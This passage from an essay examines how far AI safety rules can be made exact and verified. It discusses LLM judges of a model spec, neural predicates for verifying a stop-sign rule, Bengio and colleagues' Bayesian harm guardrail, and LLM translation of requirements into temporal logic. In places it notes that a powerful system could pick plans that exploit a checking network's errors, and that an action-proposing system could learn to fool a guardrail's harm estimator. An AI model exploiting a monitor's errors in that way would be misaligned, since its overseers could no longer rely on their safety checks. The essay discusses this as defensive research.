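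Other failures came from conflicts between rules. The Spec tells models to assume that users have good intentions and also restricts dangerous help, so any response to a request with both a legitimate and a dangerous use can break one of the two rules. A majority of the judges found fault with all five OpenAI models' responses to 9.7 per cent of the requests on which the models differed most, and to 0.7 per cent of those on which they differed least. Exact rules can also conflict, so vagueness isn't the only cause of failure.

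Courts reduce disagreement by following conventions of interpretation, and He and colleagues tried the same with models. They told the five judges to adopt one of 12 strategies, such as reading a rule narrowly or reading it according to its purpose. On the five rules with the most disagreement, the judges were the least consistent, or close to it, when they were given no strategy. Many of the strategies helped with a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the one about humanity's benefit. He and colleagues also had a model rewrite rules to reduce disagreement among simulated interpreters, and they report that this improved consistency too.

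Judges can agree and still be wrong. Telling them to read "harm" as physical injury would make them more consistent, but it would exclude the case of the lonely man who stops calling his friends, so the company would have to defend that reading. Judging responses one at a time is also testing, which proves nothing about the responses the judge hasn't seen. Level 2 therefore isn't a counterexample to the premise that proofs need exact predicates.

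### A stop sign defined by a network

Level 4 allows proofs. In *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022) consider the rule that a self-driving car must slow down when a stop sign appears in front of it. Like "car", "stop sign" has no definition in terms of pixels. They point out that anyone who could write such a definition could program the detector directly, without machine learning.

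They suggest training a second network instead. The network under test, $f$, takes a camera image and outputs "left", "right", "accelerate" or "decelerate". The other network, $g$, takes an image and outputs "yes" if it detects a stop sign. The specification is:

$$\{\vec{x}_1 = \vec{x}_2\}\quad y_1 \leftarrow f(\vec{x}_1) \,\wedge\, y_2 \leftarrow g(\vec{x}_2)\quad \{y_2 = \text{yes} \rightarrow y_1 = \text{decelerate}\}$$

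The first pair of braces contains the assumption that both networks receive the same image. The middle part runs the networks and stores their outputs. The second pair of braces contains the condition those outputs must meet. The condition $y_2 = \text{yes}$ is a neural predicate, because a trained network's output determines whether it is true.

A solver turns both networks into one set of equations and searches for an image for which $g$ outputs "yes" and $f$ outputs anything except "decelerate". If no such image exists, the proof covers every possible image of that size, including ones that no camera would produce. But it shows only that the car slows down for images that $g$ labels as stop signs, and $g$ may mislabel some images.

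Apart from rounding errors, a neural predicate meets all three conditions for exactness, because a trained network gives every image a definite answer that anyone with a copy can compute. So neural predicates don't refute premise 1 either. A drafter can use one to get an exact predicate without writing it by hand, but its boundary may still not match the concept closely enough.

Xie and colleagues built their tool on Marabou, another solver from the researchers behind Reluplex. They tested it on image classifiers, not on a network that drives. The simpler property they checked was that whenever $g$ recognises an image as belonging to a certain class, $f$ assigns it to that class. The networks had only a few dozen hidden units. For German traffic signs shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels, the tool proved the property for every network. For handwritten digits, it found a counterexample in every run except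 one, which reached the time limit. They suspect that the low resolution of the traffic signs explains the difference. The property also holds trivially if $g$ never outputs "yes", so somebody has to check that $g$ does recognise signs.

Another of their neural predicates represents "realistic image". They trained an autoencoder, a network that tries to reproduce its input and does so badly when the input is unlike its training images. Their specification required confident answers only for images that the autoencoder could reproduce to within a set error $\varepsilon$. The solver's counterexamples looked like random noise without this condition but much more like handwritten digits with it, which makes them more useful to an engineer who wants to fix the network.

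### The regress objection

Nobody has specified what would make $g$ correct. If $f$ needs a second network because people can't define a stop sign in pixels, then $g$ seems to need a third for the same reason, and so on. For example, if neither network recognises the snow-covered stop sign, the solver finds no counterexample there, and the car drives through the junction without stopping.

One reply is that the regress can end in a measurement. Once the proof succeeds, $f$ can miss a real stop sign only if $g$ misses it too, which means that

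$$P(f \text{ doesn't slow down} \mid \text{stop sign}) \;\le\; P(g \text{ outputs "no"} \mid \text{stop sign})$$

If tests show that $g$ misses one stop sign in 1,000, then $f$ fails to slow down for at most one in 1,000 under the same conditions. Testing $f$ directly would be simpler for a single car, but a well-tested $g$ can be used to check many cars. Xie and colleagues suggest public collections of such networks, and reference networks from regulators or inspection bodies such as Germany's TÜV, which would let every checker use the same predicate.

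They also recommend training $g$ on different data from $f$, preferably with a different architecture. Two networks trained on the same summer photographs would probably both miss the sign in the snow. If $g$ had been trained on snowy scenes too, the attempted proof would be more likely to fail there and reveal the fault in $f$.

The inequality covers only missed signs. The specification also requires $f$ to copy all of $g$'s false alarms, so if $g$ outputs "yes" for a red balloon, a car that passes verification must slow down for it.

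Hand-written definitions lead to a similar regress, as a defender of neural predicates can add. Someone who defines a stop sign as a red octagon with the word "stop" on it still has to explain "red", and eventually has to rely on what people see. But anyone can read a written definition and argue with it, whereas a network's mistakes are hidden among its parameters until someone finds an image that triggers them.

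This difference matters more when a powerful system has a reason to look for the mistakes. A miss rate of one in 1,000 on ordinary images is little evidence of how often a network will miss problems in plans that an AI system selected because the network approves of them. This is another example of Goodhart's law. Dalrymple and colleagues have a related worry about reward learning, in which a system learns what people want from data such as their choices. Even unlimited data usually fit more than one set of preferences. If a man always picks tea over coffee, his choices show which he prefers but not how strongly, so a system can only guess how much risk he would accept for a cup of tea.

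Neural predicates that detect harm are also difficult to use because of their size. The solver has to analyse the predicate network and the network being verified together, and a network that could recognise harmful advice would probably be a language model, far too large for current verifiers.

### A probability of harm

A drafter who is unsure what "harmful" means could keep several interpretations and give each a weight. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that could work this way. Before an AI system acts, the guardrail estimates an upper bound on the probability of harm and blocks the action if the bound is above a cut-off. The estimate uses many theories of how the world works, weighted by Bayes' rule according to their initial plausibility and how well they predicted the data so far. The theories can also include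 different interpretations of the safety specification.

In the mathematics, harm either happens or doesn't, with a probability that depends on the theory. The researchers list as an open problem how to turn a sentence in ordinary language into a distribution over formal interpretations. The following example assumes this problem has been solved and shows what the guardrail would then do.

Suppose the chatbot is about to tell the smoker with a cough to wait 40 days. The guardrail has three interpretations of "harmful", with invented figures:

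| The advice is harmful if, because she waited, … | Weight | Probability of harm | Weight × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: she dies earlier | 0.6 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B: she needs more treatment | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| C: she spends weeks in avoidable worry | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 |

The last column adds up to an average probability of 11.6 per cent. This isn't a safe bound, because the probability is 20 per cent if B is right and 50 per cent if C is right.

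Bengio and colleagues offer two methods that are more cautious. The first picks the theory with the largest product of weight and harm probability, which here is B, and uses that theory's harm probability, 20 per cent, as the bound. This bound is valid if the true theory has the greatest weight. Let the true theory have weight $w^*$ and harm probability $h^*$, and let the chosen theory have $\tilde w$ and $\tilde h$. The choice ensures that $\tilde w \tilde h \ge w^* h^*$, so if $\tilde w \le w^*$, then $\tilde h \ge h^*$. In the example, 20 per cent is a valid bound if A or B is true but not if C is. Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory will have the greatest weight after enough independent observations of the same kind, but they don't prove how many are enough.

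The second method is for a world in which conditions change. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those above it. The fraction is $0.3/0.9$, or one third, for B and $0.1/1$, or one tenth, for C. The guardrail then uses the highest probability among the theories it has kept. With a cut-off of 15 per cent, the results are:

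| Method | Theories used | Estimate | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | A, B and C | 11.6% | Allow |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | A | 1% | Allow |
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | A and B | 20% | Block |
| $\alpha = 0.05$ | A, B and C | 50% | Block |

The true theory stays in the set at all times with probability at least $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is less than $\delta$ times the theory's weight before any data arrived. For a 95 per cent guarantee and an initial weight of 0.1, $\alpha$ must be below 0.005, which is very cautious.

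Using the highest estimate from any interpretation resembles the supervaluationist policy of allowing only what is harmless on every precisification, while averaging the estimates is closer to assigning a degree of truth. But the theorems assume that one of the theories is true. If A, B and C are equally legitimate ways to make "harmful" precise, this assumption fails, and we can't use data about coughs to choose between them. The researchers describe a similar difficulty with two theories that differ only in whether "harm" refers to harm itself or to a record of it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so their relative weights never change. The weights the drafter gave A, B and C would also stay the same unless the data included people's judgements about what counts as harm.

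The cut-off is exact, but someone has to choose it. If it were 10 per cent instead of 15, the guardrail would block the advice when using the average too. The meaning of "harmful" doesn't favour either number, although people may find it easier to negotiate an acceptable level of risk than a definition.

A cut-off for the risk of each action can also allow a high total risk. Bengio and colleagues tested their guardrails in a simulated game with ten options and up to 25 turns, in which too large a reward caused an explosion that ended the game. Even a guardrail that used the true probabilities allowed many explosions at a cut-off of 10 per cent, because taking a 10 per cent risk 25 times gives a total risk of about 93 per cent. Limiting the risk over all 25 turns to 10 per cent would require a cut-off of about 0.4 per cent. The guardrails that had to estimate the risk rejected almost every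 option when $\alpha$ was close to 0, and usually underestimated how dangerous the bad options were when $\alpha$ was large.

A probabilistic guarantee therefore replaces "harmful" with another exact predicate, "the estimated probability of harm is above the cut-off". In practice, a neural network would have to estimate that probability, and the researchers ask how to stop the system that proposes actions from learning to exploit the network's errors. The regress objection also applies to that network.

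### Translating requirements into logic

At level 5, AI systems write the formal conditions and people audit them. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) tested how well language models write such conditions. They asked six models, the newest from late 2025, to translate each of 15 requirements from real software documents five times, then checked all 450 formulas by hand. GPT 5.2 was right on 83 per cent of its attempts and GPT 5-mini, the weakest, on 63 per cent. Every model translated at least 87 per cent of the requirements correctly at least once in five attempts.

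The difficulty of a requirement depended less on its length than on what it left implicit. One short requirement allows operators to override an automatic setting by hand, except under two conditions called EMCON and HERO. GPT 5-mini's translation was

$$\mathbf{G}\,[\,(a \wedge \neg e \wedge \neg h) \rightarrow \mathbf{X}\,p\,]$$

where $a$ means that the automatic setting is active, $e$ and $h$ that EMCON or HERO is in force, and $p$ that the override is permitted. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at all times", as before, and $\mathbf{X}$ means "at the next moment". The formula requires the system to permit the override when neither condition is in force. During EMCON, however, the "if" part is false, which makes the whole conditional true whether or not the system permits the override. A system that always permitted it would satisfy the formula and break the requirement. The missing part is a prohibition,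 such as $\mathbf{G}\,[(e \vee h) \rightarrow \neg p]$. Only 17 per cent of the translations of this requirement were correct.

A verifier could prove the faulty formula without detecting the fault. Checking the grammar wouldn't help either, since only two of the 137 errors Newcomb and Ochoa recorded were syntax errors. In 32 cases the formula left out part of the requirement, and in 23 it could be true even when the system broke the requirement. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) reports a similar pattern with a different method, Req2LTL, which breaks each requirement into a structured intermediate form before producing a formula. All of its formulas were grammatical, but only 88.4 per cent had the right meaning.

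People can look for errors of meaning in several ways. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain in plain language how its formula matched the requirement, and they recommend a program that draws formulas as timelines for engineers who don't read logic. They also describe nl2spec, a tool that shows which phrase produced which part of the formula, so a user can correct one part without rewriting the rest. These aids should help, but a model that has mistranslated a requirement may still produce a convincing explanation of the wrong formula.

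Repeating the translation and comparing the results gives only limited evidence that a formula is correct. GPT 5.2 was the most accurate model but also the least likely to produce the same formula twice, partly because it expressed the same meaning in different ways. The comparison would therefore have to test whether two formulas are logically equivalent rather than whether they look alike. Even then, several attempts can make the same mistake, as they often did with the override.

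*Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) reports that some tools check whether requirements contradict one another, and that earlier translation systems oversimplified specifications and invented parts of them. A contradiction check can expose an invented rule that conflicts with a real one. It would probably miss the faulty override formula, which requires too little and so is unlikely to contradict anything.

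Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems generate cases on which two candidate specifications differ. If one translation of the override rule included the prohibition and another didn't, the system could describe an override during EMCON and ask an engineer whether it should be possible. She could answer without knowing formal logic. This seems the most promising check, as long as at least one candidate is right about the case.

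Translating a requirement into temporal logic doesn't make its predicates more exact. "The chatbot never gives harmful advice" becomes $\mathbf{G}\,\neg h$, where $h$ means that the chatbot is giving harmful advice. The translation is good, but someone still has to decide when $h$ is true.
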